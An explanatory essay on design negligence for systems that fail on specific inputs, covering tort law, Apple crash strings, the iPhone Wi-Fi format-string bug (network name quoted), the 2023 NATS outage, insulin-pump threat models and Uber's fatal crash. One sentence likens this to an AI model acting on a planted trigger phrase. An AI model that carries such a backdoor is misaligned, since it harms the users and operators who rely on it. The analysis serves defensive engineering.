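# Is a system that fails dangerously on certain inputs negligently designed? Anticipating malicious input

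## What the question asks, and the terms it needs

Some systems handle nearly every input safely but do harm when they receive a particular one, such as a word, a sensor reading, a file, or a number outside the range the designer had in mind. Engineers, safety regulators and courts have to decide whether the designer of such a system was at fault. A common answer is that if a machine does harm whenever it receives a certain word, its builder is to blame, because a word by itself injures nobody and a competent builder would have made a machine that could receive it safely.

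The answer "yes" has a strong version and a weak one, which people often confuse. The strong version holds that any input that triggers a dangerous failure proves negligence. The weak version holds that such an input proves negligence only if the designer could have foreseen it and left out a reasonable precaution against it. The weak version is more work for a judge, who has to find out what the designer knew or could have known and what a precaution would have cost. Both versions need testing against what engineers can do and what courts hold.

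Some engineers hold something close to the strong version. In the dialogue *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky recounts an exchange with someone who doubted that an AI system could improve itself very quickly and so saw little need to guard against it. Yudkowsky replied that it should not be the designer's job to guess the speed. If a program will hurt you when some speed turns out to be possible, you have written "the wrong code". The same principle, applied to inputs, covers every word or number that could trigger a failure. But the principle is about what to build, and showing that a designer was negligent takes a further argument. Yudkowsky does not argue that everyone who writes the wrong code is careless, and the security expert in his dialogue concedes that even a very good design is never absolutely secure.

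### The lift and the impossible floor

Take a lift in a building with twenty floors, numbered 1 to 20. Its controller, a small computer, receives floor numbers from the buttons in the car and from a network link to the reception desk. Anything the controller receives from outside and acts on is *input*, so the readings from the door sensors count too. For each floor number the controller looks up a height in a table and drives the car to that height. One day the number 99 arrives over the network. The table has no entry for 99, but the program never checks. It reads whatever happens to sit in memory beyond the end of the table, treats that as a height, and sends the car at full speed towards the top of the shaft. (A real lift has separate limit switches and brakes to catch this. Suppose that this one has none.)

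Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues (2004) named these steps in *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, to try to give reliability engineers and security engineers a shared vocabulary. A *fault* is the cause of an error, here the missing check. An *error* is the part of the system's internal state that is wrong, here the meaningless height in memory. A *failure* is the event in which the system's service stops being correct, here the car heading for the roof. Many errors never cause a failure, as when another command overwrites the height before the motor starts.

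A fault can also lie dormant for years until a particular input activates it. Avižienis and colleagues call that input the activation pattern. A plainer name is *triggering input*, meaning an input, malicious or not, on which a system fails although it works on nearly all others.

Their scheme partly supports the common answer about blame. They class a harmful input as an external fault, and they hold that an external fault can cause an error only where the system already contains a vulnerability, meaning an internal fault that lets the external one do harm. The number 99 could not cause an error in a lift that checked its numbers, so the failure proves that the lift had an internal fault.

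But in this vocabulary a "fault" is the "adjudged or hypothesized cause" of an error, whether or not anyone is to blame. The cause may be a worn part, a slip, or a flaw in a component that the maker bought from someone else. Avižienis and colleagues add that no system is ever totally safe or secure, since some faults are unavoidable. This is a problem for the strong version, because if faults survive in every large system, many careful designers would already be negligent, even before any input exposes the faults.

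A designer might also reply that the controller did what the written specification required. Suppose the specification reads "drive the car to the requested floor" and does not mention floors that do not exist. Avižienis and colleagues define failure by what the system is for rather than by what its specification says, so on their account the lift still failed, and the specification was faulty because it left this case out. They admit that such failures are open to dispute and that people may recognise them only from their consequences. On this account, the specification's author made the mistake rather than the programmer, but both may well work for the same company.

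A *dangerous failure* is one that can injure people or cause serious damage. A lift that stops working when it receives the input 99 has also failed, but not dangerously, because its passengers can take the stairs. Safety engineers use narrower definitions, which vary between standards. According to *Safe vs Dangerous*, by an engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, counts a failure as safe only if it puts the system into a safe state or makes that more likely. The car industry's standard, ISO 26262, stays closer to the wording of the 1998 edition, so the same failure can be safe under one standard and not under the other.

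The engineer gives the example of a toxic gas sensor, accurate to within 2%, that develops a flaw and under-reads by 1%. One could call the flaw dangerous because it makes an alarm less likely, or inconsequential because the reading is still within tolerance. The plain meaning of "dangerous" is enough for discussing blame, but someone reading a safety certificate should check which definition it uses.

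A *fail-safe* system enters a state that harms nobody when something goes wrong. A fail-safe lift would ignore the 99, or stop at the nearest floor and open its doors. Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-safe if its failures are, to an acceptable extent, all minor. A failure is minor if the harm it does is about as great as the benefit of correct service, and catastrophic if the harm is orders of magnitude greater.

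They distinguish this from fail-halt, which describes a system that stops. Stopping works well for a lift standing at a floor, much less well for a lift between floors during a fire, and not at all for an aircraft engine in flight. Safety can also conflict with availability. If a lift shuts down whenever it receives an unusual number, anyone who can send such a number can shut it down.

### Accident and attack

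The 99 might have come from a corrupted message or a receptionist's typing error, either of which would make it *accidental input*. Or somebody might have discovered what 99 does and sent it on purpose. That would make it *malicious input*, which is input chosen to make the system do harm or stop working. The fault in the controller is the same missing check in both cases, but the chance that the triggering input will ever arrive is different.

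Yudkowsky's dialogue uses arithmetic to show how large the change can be. Suppose a program takes one kilobyte of input at a time, or 8,000 bits, which allows 2^8000 different inputs, roughly 10^2400. If 10^100 of them make the program misbehave, the bad inputs are only one in 10^2300 of the total. At a billion random inputs per second, the average wait for the first bad one is about 10^2291 seconds, while the universe is only some 4 × 10^17 seconds old. Neither ordinary use nor random testing would find one. But an adversary who understands the program may be able to work out a bad input directly. An estimate such as "once in a million years" can therefore be correct for accidents but worthless when someone is attacking the program.

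The lift's triggering inputs are far easier to find. If the floor number is stored in a single byte, 236 of its 256 possible values are floors that don't exist, and a tester who typed numbers at random would hit one almost at once. The strong version treats all triggering inputs alike, even though a designer could have found some much more easily than others.

Anderson and Needham, in *Programming Satan's Computer*, describe the design of short exchanges of coded messages over a network on which an opponent can alter any message. They write that the designer is in effect programming a computer that gives wrong answers at "the most inconvenient possible moment". They contrast this harder problem with programming Murphy's computer, on which things go wrong only by chance. Schneier (2001), in *Foreword to Security Engineering by Ross Anderson*, also distinguishes random faults from an intelligent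 adversary, and adds that the adversary comes back again and again.

The fact that an input was malicious is poor evidence of whether the designer was careful or careless. An adversary looks for inputs that nobody thought of, but that alone does not excuse the designer. Anderson and Needham cite surveys of banking systems and utility meters in which the great majority of actual security failures came from opportunists exploiting blunders in design and management, and few involved clever attacks on the cryptography. Avižienis and colleagues likewise describe the typical flaw behind an attack as an honest programming mistake, such as failing to check how much data is going into a fixed space in memory.

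### Negligence, strict liability and design defect

The legal terms belong to tort law, the body of rules under which an injured person can claim compensation for a civil wrong. *Negligence* is harm that someone causes by failing to take the care that a reasonable person in that position owed to others. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), an American plaintiff must ordinarily prove four things:

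- **Duty.** The lift's maker owed its passengers reasonable care.
- **Breach.** The maker fell short of that care, for instance by leaving out a check that a reasonable maker would have included.
- **Causation.** The injury would not have happened without the breach, and the link between them is direct enough for the law to recognise. Defendants normally answer only for injuries that they could reasonably have anticipated.
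- **Damage.** The passenger suffered an injury of a kind for which courts award compensation.

Lawyers do not always divide negligence into four elements. Canadian courts have listed anywhere from two to five, according to the UBC Wiki, and scholars who prefer five treat factual and legal causation as separate elements.

Of the elements on this list, breach is the hardest for the strong version to establish. If a certain number sends the car into the roof every time, that is excellent evidence that the missing check caused the injury. It is much poorer evidence of breach, because it does not show what a reasonable maker would have done. The damage requirement also rules out some cases. American courts are reluctant to hear negligence claims for purely economic loss, so someone whose phone crashes on receiving a certain text message may have no claim, even if the grievance is real.

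Breach depends on the *standard of care*, the level of precaution a court uses to judge the designer's conduct. A motorist owes reasonable care, while a doctor must meet the medical profession's prevailing standard. Manufacturers in the United States owe reasonable care in designing products as well as in making them, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety* (2026), a guide for legal practitioners. The Hand formula, one way to decide what is reasonable, compares the cost of a precaution with the probability and size of the harm.

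*Strict liability* is responsibility for harm without proof that anyone was careless. According to the Congressional Research Service, the plaintiff in an American product case must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was defective when sold, and that the defect caused the injury. One reason for this rule is that a business can bear the loss, or insure against it, more easily than the person it injures.

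The next term in the argument is "defective". The Congressional Research Service's *Products Liability* describes a manufacturing defect as a departure from the maker's own design. A lift that left the factory with a cracked cable has a defect of this kind. A *design defect* is a flaw in the design itself, which makes every unit less safe than the law requires. The missing check is a design defect because every lift of that model will act on the number 99.

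American courts use two main tests for a design defect. The older one compares the product's safety with what consumers expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half the states have dropped or restricted it in favour of a test that weighs a design's risks against its usefulness. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American law, requires the plaintiff to show that a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks. The law firm Bradley (2014) recalls that this requirement caused a furore among judges, practitioners and academics. According to the New Jersey Courts' notes to a jury instruction, the alternative must be practical, feasible and safer overall. For the lift, one line of code comparing the number with 20 would meet this requirement.

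By contrast, the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) defines a product as defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December to 8 December.

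### Three judgements that can come apart

"Badly engineered", "defective" and "negligent" are judgements about different things. An engineer who calls a system badly engineered is comparing the work with good practice. "Defective" and "negligent" are legal findings, the first about the product and the second about somebody's conduct. Lawyers at Epstein Becker Green drew this distinction in April 2026 when writing about claims over AI.

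Small changes to the lift show that bad engineering, a defect and negligence can occur separately. Suppose first that the number 99 only makes the lift stop at a floor with its doors open until a technician comes. That is bad engineering, but it is probably not a defect under the European directive, where the test is safety rather than fitness for use. There is no negligence claim either, because nobody is hurt.

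Now suppose the maker reviewed the controller thoroughly and tested it for months, but the car runs away only when 99 arrives in the same millisecond as a door sensor resets. Avižienis and colleagues observe that most faults remaining in large, complex software are elusive in this way, with triggers that are rare and very hard to reproduce. If a passenger is hurt, a court might well find that the maker took reasonable care, but the product could still be defective. Under the European directive, the maker can escape liability by proving that the state of scientific and technical knowledge did not allow anyone to discover the defect, which is much harder than proving that a reasonable maker would have missed it. (Some member states may keep existing exceptions to this defence.) If a reasonable maker would have missed the defect but existing knowledge allowed someone to discover it, the maker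 is liable without having been negligent.

Careless conduct without a defective design is rare. A team might skip testing and produce a safe lift by luck. Its conduct would be careless, but a manufacturer "hardly can be at fault" for selling a safe design, as the law-journal article *Design Defects* puts it, so a negligent-design claim also needs a defect. How much the findings of negligence and defect can differ depends on the test for a defect. If a plaintiff must prove both a foreseeable risk and a reasonable alternative, most evidence of a defect is also evidence of negligence. Courts in the United States are still working out whether to treat AI systems as products or services. If a court chooses services, the case depends on the provider's conduct.

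Bad engineering and negligence are harder to separate, because both concern the quality of somebody's work. A programmer may have forgotten the check, or someone may have decided to leave it out to save money or keep the controller fast. Avižienis and colleagues call the first a mistake and the second a bad decision. In their scheme, either counts as an accident if the person responsible was competent to do the job, and as an incompetence fault if not. They also apply the idea of incompetence to whole teams and organisations. They offer no engineering test for telling accident from incompetence, and write that when people have been hurt, a board of inquiry or a court will probably have to decide.

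## Computers that fail on particular words

The lift that runs away on the number 99 is invented, but real computers have failed on particular strings of characters. Three well-known cases involved text that reached Apple's phones and computers. In a fourth, a three-letter code in an airliner's flight plan shut down the software that processes flight plans for British air traffic control.

### Text that crashed phones and computers

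In 2013 pranksters found that a short, meaningless mix of Cyrillic and Arabic characters crashed programs that tried to display it on an iPhone or Mac. The Register's *Anatomy of a killer bug* traces the crash back through the machine code. CoreText, the component that drew text on Apple's devices, calculated a length of −1 for this string. It then passed that number, as the length of a list, to a library routine that adds up the numbers in a list.

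The routine had no way to represent a negative number. CoreText stored −1 as 64 ones in binary, and the routine read them as 2^64 − 1, or about 18 billion billion. It began adding up that many numbers, ran past the end of the list, and tried to read memory that the program was not allowed to access. The operating system then shut down the program, as it does after any such attempt.

The Register could not establish why CoreText produced a negative length, but comparing the length with zero just before the addition would have caught it, much as a comparison with 20 would have caught the 99 in the lift. A few people had noticed the bug six months earlier, and it appeared on a conference slide that April, but hardly anyone paid attention until a trigger string turned up on a Russian website. Facebook then had to block the string from status updates. Apple's next operating systems, which were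 about to be released, no longer had the bug.

Two years later, a different string caused a similar failure. Roberts (2015), in *New iPhone bug reportedly crashes users' phones with a text*, described a message containing the words "effective" and "power" followed by Arabic, Chinese and other characters. An iPhone that received it crashed and restarted, and some owners could not open their messages until the sender sent another one. Apple blamed "a specific series of unicode characters" (Unicode is the standard that assigns a number to every character in the world's scripts) and promised a fix. Its statement did not explain how the characters caused the crash, though some news sites suspected a fault in the code that displays Arabic.

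### A network name that the phone read as commands

In June 2021 Carl Schou reported that his iPhone had lost its Wi-Fi after joining his own network, which he had named `%p%s%s%s%s%n`. Neither restarting the phone nor renaming the network helped.

The failure comes from how programs write messages. A programmer supplies a template, such as "Joining network %s", and the text that should replace the `%s`. The percent sign marks a command to the formatting function, and `%s` tells it to fetch the text stored at a given address in memory. *Quick Analysis for the SSID Format String Bug* (2021) reports that the iPhone's Wi-Fi program correctly put the name of Schou's network into a log message, but then passed the finished message to a logging function that treated it as a new template.

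This second pass was harmless with an ordinary name because the message contained no percent signs, but Schou's network name contained six. When the logging function reached an `%s`, it looked for an address that nobody had supplied, used whatever value it found instead, and crashed while trying to measure the text at that address. The phone had also saved the name. According to The Record's *That iPhone WiFi crash bug is far worse than initially thought*, it kept rereading the name and crashing until the owner reset the network settings from the menu.

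Programmers call this a format string bug, and it can do more than crash a program. The Record reported that the security firm ZecOps had found another pattern of network name with far worse effects. When Apple released its fix that July, it warned that joining a malicious network might allow "arbitrary code execution", meaning an attacker could run their own program on the phone. MacRumors' *Apple Confirms iOS 14.7 Fixes WiFi Bug and Many Other Vulnerabilities* (2021) reproduces the warning. *CVE-2021-30800* (2021), the vulnerability record from Spain's cybersecurity institute INCIBE, rates the flaw's severity at 8.8 out of 10.

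### A flight plan with two places called DVL

The fourth case is much larger and far better documented. On 28 August 2023, a public holiday, NATS, the company that runs air traffic control over Britain, lost its automatic processing of flight plans. The main account is the *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), which the regulator, the Civil Aviation Authority, commissioned from a four-member panel.

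A flight plan lists the points that an aircraft will pass over, each with a short code. The plan in question was for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris, and it complied fully with the international rules. It reached Britain by way of Eurocontrol, which coordinates air traffic across Europe and whose software added extra points along the route. The message therefore held both the airline's original list and a longer one. NATS's software had to work out which stretch of the route lay in British airspace, and it went wrong as follows:

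1. It looked for the point where the aircraft would enter British airspace and correctly found one called APSOV.
2. It looked for the exit point. The first candidate, SITET, was one of Eurocontrol's additions. The software accepted only points from the original list, so it rejected SITET, and then rejected ETRAT for the same reason.
3. The next candidate was DVL, the code for Deauville in northern France. Deauville was also an addition, but the original list did contain a DVL. It stood for Devil's Lake in North Dakota, which has the same code. The software accepted the match.
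4. The aircraft now appeared to leave British airspace in North Dakota, long before entering it. The software detected that this was impossible and raised a *critical exception*, an error after which it could not carry on. It disconnected itself so that no false data would reach the controllers.

A backup system took over at once. It received the same plan, ran the same software, reached the same impossible route and disconnected itself too. About 20 seconds after the plan arrived, both systems were down.

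Staff could still type in plans by hand, but only about 60 an hour, while the software handled 700 to 800 at busy times. Controllers also had four hours of stored flight data, which went out of date as aircraft changed their routes and times. To keep the traffic manageable, NATS limited flights to 360 an hour from 11:00 and to 30 an hour by 13:00.

Restarting the software did not help, and the engineers took hours to find out why. The message system that fed the software deleted a plan only after receiving confirmation that the software had processed it. It never received that confirmation for the plan from Los Angeles, so the plan stayed at the front of the queue. Every time the engineers restored the connection, the plan went through again and shut the software down. NATS called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, more than four hours into the failure, and Frequentis estimates that it found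 the solution within 30 minutes.

NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03, but by then aircraft and crews were in the wrong places. The regulator estimates that the failure affected over 700,000 people. Airlines cancelled the flights of 300,000 of them, according to its press release, *Aviation regulator publishes Independent Review into August 2023 NATS Flight Planning System*. The panel put the total cost at £75m to £100m, of which airlines bore about £65m. Nobody reported a safety incident resulting from the failure.

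### What the review found about the design

The software's designers had thought of duplicate codes. The design document NATS gave the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, described logic that would have made the software ignore any matching point that came before the aircraft entered British airspace. Frequentis Comsoft told the panel that the coding was more complex than expected and that its programmers missed this part. NATS said in its own investigation that the document described the steps in detail but that nobody had turned all of them into formal requirements.

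NATS and the supplier argued that no reasonable testing would have found the problem. According to NATS, a plan had to combine six attributes to trigger it, and the software had processed over 15 million plans, none of which had all six. NATS therefore recommended only continuing with its existing methods on this point. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel, however, expected the supplier to have tested how the software treated duplicate codes and NATS to have checked this on delivery, since NATS had specified that function. The panel told NATS to review how it assures software.

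The panel also asked why one bad plan could stop the processing of all the others. It thought that the design should have contained the damage better, for instance by *quarantining* the plan, which means setting it aside and carrying on with the rest. NATS and the supplier gave several reasons for the design they had chosen:

- Flight-plan messages have to arrive in order and none may go missing, because later messages amend earlier ones.
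- The software could not tell whether the error affected one plan or many, so carrying on might have been unsafe.
- The error stopped the software before it finished the checks that would have released the plan for manual handling.

The first two reasons are serious, because a controller with missing or wrong data about a flight is in a worse position than one handling fewer flights. But the supplier conceded that, with hindsight, the design should have prevented the backup from receiving a plan that had already stopped the main system. The panel discussed the matter at length with NATS and did not change its mind.

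Evidence that emerged after the panel finished its report weakens the third reason. In June 2024 a NATS engineer ran the plan that had caused the failure through the original 2018 version of the software, which sent it for manual handling and continued processing other plans. That version also lacked the logic for duplicate codes, but it had a separate test that detected the nonsensical route. The supplier had rewritten much of the software in 2021, and the new version lacked this test. According to NATS, more than 400,000 test plans run through the 2021 version did not reveal the gap. It was therefore possible to contain the bad plan, and for about three years NATS had used software that could do so without knowing it.

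### Four questions about any such failure

These cases suggest four questions to ask before blaming anyone. Was the input legitimate? Could the designer have expected it? What did the system do when it received the input? How difficult or expensive would it have been to contain the damage?

Whether an input was legitimate affects what the designer owed its sender. The flight plan from Los Angeles was legitimate, and somebody had to process it because the aircraft was coming whether or not the software could read its route. Schou's network name was odd but permitted, and a phone ought to be able to join a network with a percent sign in its name. The crash strings were legitimate only in that they consisted of valid characters. Roberts remarks that nobody would type the 2015 message on a normal day and that a person who sent it probably meant harm. Showing a row of blank boxes in place of the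 message would have served the phone's owner perfectly well.

Whether a designer could have expected an input depends on how narrowly one describes it. Nobody could have been expected to predict that particular flight plan, with those points in that order. But over 3,000 points around the world share a code with another, the aviation industry knows about them, and NATS had written them into its design document. The software also took only five years to process 15 million plans, so a fault that affects one plan in 15 million would stop it about once every five years.

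The same distinction applies to the Apple cases. A tester could try strings for a very long time without finding the one that produced a length of −1, but a programmer can easily foresee that a length might be wrong. Format string bugs were so familiar by 2021 that *Quick Analysis for the SSID Format String Bug* describes them as rarely seen any more. Anyone who knew about them would have known to keep outside text out of the template, without imagining a network called `%p%s%s%s%s%n`.

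In 2013, the text crashed the program displaying it on an iPhone or Mac, which is a small failure. The Wi-Fi bug was worse because the phone saved the harmful name and read it again after every restart. The British flight system had the same weakness on a larger scale, since its message queue kept sending the plan that had shut the software down. In both cases, the remedy most people try first, restarting, brought the triggering input back.

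In step 4, the NATS software rightly checked its own result, found it impossible and did not pass it on, which the lift's controller failed to do with its meaningless height. But the NATS software's only response to one impossible route was to stop processing every route.

The cost of containment depends on the precaution. NATS told the panel that reaching 80% of the software's capacity by hand would take about 200 extra staff and £10.75m a year, and that keeping specialist engineers on site at all times would take 102 extra staff and between £11.5m and £16.9m a year. The panel accepted that the first was not justified, and suggested the second only for busy periods. Writing different software for the backup, which NATS does only for its most safety-critical systems, would also have been expensive.

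By contrast, the missing test for a nonsensical route looks cheap against losses of at least £75m. The supplier had already written it once, and a permanent repair to the search for exit points was running within 21 days of the failure. Hindsight exaggerates the difference a little, since any check seems cheap once someone knows where to put it. That objection applies less to quarantining, because a system can set aside any plan that stops it, even if nobody foresaw the problem with Devil's Lake. But quarantining would have needed a design that kept messages in order and told controllers what was missing, and the review does not estimate its cost.

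Preventing the Wi-Fi bug would have taken almost no work. *iOS SSID format string bug is preventable* (2021) shows that with modern formatting tools, a program that uses outside text as a template won't compile, and that if a programmer overrides this check, the program reports an error that it can handle. According to the post, such bugs survive because of legacy code. Replacing old code throughout an operating system is a big job, but this bug could be fixed by correcting one logging call.

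The Wi-Fi bug is the hardest to excuse on these four questions, because the network name was permitted, the type of mistake was decades old, the phone kept failing after a restart, and the fix was easy. The 2013 crash is a milder case of a missing check. The flight-planning failure is mixed. The supplier left out logic that NATS had described and later dropped a test that worked, but the system as a whole was designed to put safety first and did stay safe.

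### Where the comparison with a dangerous machine is weak

None of these incidents injured anybody, as far as the published accounts show, so none was a dangerous failure in the sense that matters for the lift. People mostly used the crash strings to annoy friends. NATS's software was fail-safe with respect to collisions, because when it failed, controllers handled fewer aircraft with data they could trust.

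That safe state also partly explains why the system received less scrutiny beforehand. The regulator had chosen not to audit the 2021 rewrite because it was unlikely to introduce significant safety risks. The day's events supported that judgement, but 700,000 people still had flights delayed or cancelled, so a designer can meet a safety duty in full and still cause widespread disruption. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel recommended that the regulator give more weight to lost capacity when it decides what to audit.

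A similar failure occurred on 8 September 2026, when controllers in the London area lost some of their live flight data. In its preliminary report, NATS (2026) attributes this to an old, previously unknown software defect and several very specific events occurring at the same moment, and finds no connection with the failure of 2023. The trigger was a coincidence of timing, as with the lift that runs away only if 99 arrives as a door sensor resets. The failure disrupted more than 2,000 flights, but controllers could see and speak to every aircraft throughout. Muncaster (2026), in *NATS Air Traffic Control Failure Cost UK Economy £33m*, reports the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate of the cost.

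The Wi-Fi flaw comes closer to the dangerous machine, because it could have let an attacker choose what the phone did next. In the other cases, the triggering input only made something stop. The lift keeps running and acts on the bad value, just as an AI model keeps running and acts on a trigger phrase somebody has planted in it. The harm then depends on what the machine can do, and the operator may get no alarm.

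## Deciding which inputs to expect

Designers can guard against an input only if they have some idea that it might arrive. Security engineers record these expectations in a *threat model*, which describes who might attack a system, what they could send it and what they stand to gain. A designer who cares about safety should include accidental inputs too, because a mistyped number can do as much harm as a forged one.

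Both are a danger with an insulin pump, which people with diabetes wear to deliver the hormone that lowers blood sugar. In June 2019 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) warned that a stranger could connect by radio to certain MiniMed pumps, made by Medtronic, and change their settings. The pump could then deliver too much insulin, causing low blood sugar, or stop delivering it, causing high blood sugar and ketoacidosis, a build-up of acids in the blood, according to the FDA's account quoted in The Register (2019). Either can be fatal. Medtronic recalled the pumps, which it could not update. About 4,000 American patients may have been affected, according to ACP's *Cybersecurity warning issued for certain insulin pumps* (2019), a notice from the American College of Physicians. The FDA knew of no confirmed harm to a patient, according to AACE's *FDA issues warning* (2019).

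### From channels to inputs

Suppose a company is designing a new pump that measures the patient's blood sugar and sets the dose itself. Its engineers could build their threat model in this order:

1. List every channel through which input reaches the pump.
2. For each channel, write down who is meant to control it and who else could.
3. Name the harms that the pump must not cause.
4. Work backwards from each harm to the inputs that could cause it.
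5. Rank those inputs, so that the worst and the easiest get attention first.

The first two steps might produce this table:

| Channel | Who is meant to control it | Who or what else could |
|---|---|---|
| Buttons on the pump | The patient or a carer | A child, or a tired patient who enters 25 instead of 2.5 |
| Remote control, by radio | The patient | Anyone within range who can imitate it |
| Glucose monitor, by radio | The sensor on the patient's body | A loose sensor, or anyone within range who can imitate it |
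| USB link to a computer | The patient or a clinic | Malicious software on that computer |
| Software updates | The company | Anyone who can get into the company's systems |

Measurements belong on the list of expected inputs, but they are easy to leave off because a reading doesn't look like a command. In the systems that *Securing Automated Insulin Delivery Systems* (2025) reviews, an algorithm adjusts the insulin according to the glucose monitor's readings, so anyone who can forge a reading can influence the dose. Designers may also want to ask who handles a message on its way to the system. Eurocontrol, for example, handled the flight plan that stopped NATS's software.

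The tired patient's mistake belongs in the table as much as the stranger's radio attack. Under safety standards, the mistake counts as reasonably foreseeable misuse, and designers are expected to plan for it.

The list of harms should be short and should leave out causes. For an insulin pump, two harms are enough: the patient gets too much insulin for their blood sugar at the time, or too little. "A hacker forges a dose command" doesn't belong on the list because it is only one cause of getting too much insulin. An engineer who starts from it may never consider other causes, such as a loose sensor.

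### Working backwards from the harm

For the fourth step, engineers can use Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which grew out of the work of MIT engineer Nancy Leveson. They draw the system as a set of controllers that give commands to other parts and receive feedback from them. In the pump, the dosing algorithm is a controller that commands the motor pushing out the insulin and receives feedback from the glucose monitor.

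A command is unsafe only in a particular context, according to *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026), which applies STPA to the risk of losing control of AI systems. Ten units of insulin may be the right treatment after a large meal, but the same dose can kill someone whose blood sugar is low.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines an *unsafe control action* as one that will lead to a hazard in a particular context and a worst-case environment. The analyst takes each command and looks for four ways in which it could do so. For the command "deliver insulin", they might be:

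- The command never comes. Blood sugar is high and the pump delivers nothing.
- The command comes when it shouldn't, or with the wrong amount. Blood sugar is low and the pump delivers a full dose.
- The command comes at the wrong time or in the wrong order. The dose for lunch arrives two hours late, just as the patient goes for a run.
- The command lasts too long or stops too soon. The pump begins a slow delivery at bedtime and is still going at noon.

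The analyst first lists the dangerous actions a system could take, ignoring their causes and any existing safeguards, then asks how each could happen. For example, an insulin pump could deliver the full dose when blood sugar is low because the sensor came loose and reported a high value, or because the patient typed 25 instead of 2.5.

The security version of the method, STPA-Sec, has similar steps, but the analyst also asks how somebody could cause the unsafe command on purpose. An attacker could imitate the sensor or the remote control, or record a genuine command and send it again later. The engineers don't need to know who the attacker is. According to *Data-flow-based adaption of the System-Theoretic Process Analysis for Security (STPA-Sec)*, the method concentrates on controlling the system's vulnerabilities instead of avoiding threats.

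*From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies STPA to an insulin system in which a machine-learning program sets the dose. It considers four control actions: setting the amount, setting the time, delivering the insulin and monitoring the glucose level. The last is an odd choice, since STPA normally treats a sensor reading as feedback. The paper identifies 17 unsafe control actions, nearly all of which involve too much or too little insulin. A team can review 17 actions one by one, but it could never review every possible radio message. The paper attributes the dangers to functional failures such as inaccurate readings, but forged readings would lead to the same wrong doses.

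According to *Complying with ISO 26262 and ISO/SAE 21434*, which proposes a combined safety and security method for cars, STPA identifies the unsafe command but does not show how an attack spreads from one component to another until it causes that command. Engineers need a second tool to trace the attacker's route and estimate its difficulty.

### Ranking attacks by what they cost

Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, described such a tool. The analyst writes the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of achieving it underneath, then breaks each of those down further. Some branches are alternatives (OR) and others are steps that the attacker must all complete (AND). Once each step at the bottom has a cost, the rest is arithmetic:

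- cost of an OR branch = the cost of its cheapest alternative
- cost of an AND branch = the sum of the costs of its steps

Suppose the attacker's goal is to give one patient an overdose, and the engineers come up with three alternatives. (The prices are invented.)

- Send a false dose command. This takes a suitable radio ($300) and getting close to the patient ($100), so $400.
- Imitate the glucose monitor. This takes the same radio and the same approach, plus working out how the monitor encodes its messages ($5,000), so $5,400.
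- Bribe someone at the company to alter the pump's software, for $50,000.

The cheapest attack costs $400. Suppose the engineers make the pump check a cryptographic signature on every dose command, and forging one would cost $100,000. The first attack now costs $100,400, but the attacker can switch to the false glucose reading for $5,400, so the company has raised the attacker's cost by only $5,000. In Schneier's similar example about a safe, the cheapest attack is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. Paying that person a higher salary raises the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cheapest attack rises only to $60,000, presumably the price of hiring thugs to threaten them.

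Cost alone is a poor way to rank attacks on a pump. The bribe is expensive, but altered software could reach every patient at once, so the engineers might well deal with that attack first. The figures also depend on the attacker. O'Reilly's *An Alternative*, part of a book on secure servers, notes that its cost estimates assume an attacker who hires other people, and suggests that hours may be a better measure for one who already has the skills. And costs fall over time, because once somebody has worked out the monitor's encoding and published it as an app, the next attacker saves the $5,000.

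### Why an adversary changes the arithmetic

With accidents, an engineer can also rank inputs by how often they are likely to occur. This fails when somebody chooses the input, as in Yudkowsky's example of the one-kilobyte program, whose harmful inputs would never turn up by chance alone. *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* limits that result to cases where the way inputs arrive is "uncorrelated" with whether they are harmful. Uniformly random input, where every possible kilobyte is equally likely, meets that condition, but an attacker's input does not because the attacker is looking for harmful ones.

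An attacker who learns from each attempt can find a rare input much faster than one who guesses at random. Suppose the pump obeys any radio command that begins with the right eight-digit code. A random guess has a one in 100 million chance of being right. But suppose the pump checks the digits one by one and takes slightly longer to reject a code whose first digits are right. An attacker who times the rejections can find the first digit in at most ten tries, the second in another ten, and the whole code in at most 80, even though a random guess is still as unlikely to work as before.

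The security expert in Yudkowsky's dialogue says that the adversary matters less than the "optimization", because anything that systematically favours harmful inputs has the same effect as an adversary, even if it isn't hostile.

The assumption that inputs are uniformly random can also fail without an attacker, because ordinary inputs follow patterns. Flight plans resemble other flight plans, and people on a road mostly behave in familiar ways. If a harmful input is among the ordinary ones, it will eventually occur without anyone seeking it out.

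### The pedestrian whom Uber's software did not expect

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo carrying Uber's experimental driving software struck and killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a main road, 380 feet from the nearest crosswalk. The National Transportation Safety Board found that the software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian, and that its design "did not include consideration for jaywalking pedestrians".

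The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane and that an unknown object would stay where it was. It assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk, but if it consistently classified her as a pedestrian, it might still predict from her speed that she would cross.

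Uber's self-driving system never classified the woman as a pedestrian. It labelled her a vehicle, then unknown, then a vehicle again, and later a bicycle. Each time the label changed, it discarded her previous positions, so it treated her as an object that was standing still or moving along the next lane. It did not detect that she was in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact, when it could no longer avoid her within the braking limit Uber had set. The car hit her at 39 mph.

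Uber had plenty of reason to expect someone like her. Its cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. Their human operators told investigators that they occasionally met people crossing between junctions, and Uber's training prepared them for it. But the prediction software made almost no provision for such crossings. The NTSB concluded that anyone testing self-driving cars in a city should expect people to cross this way.

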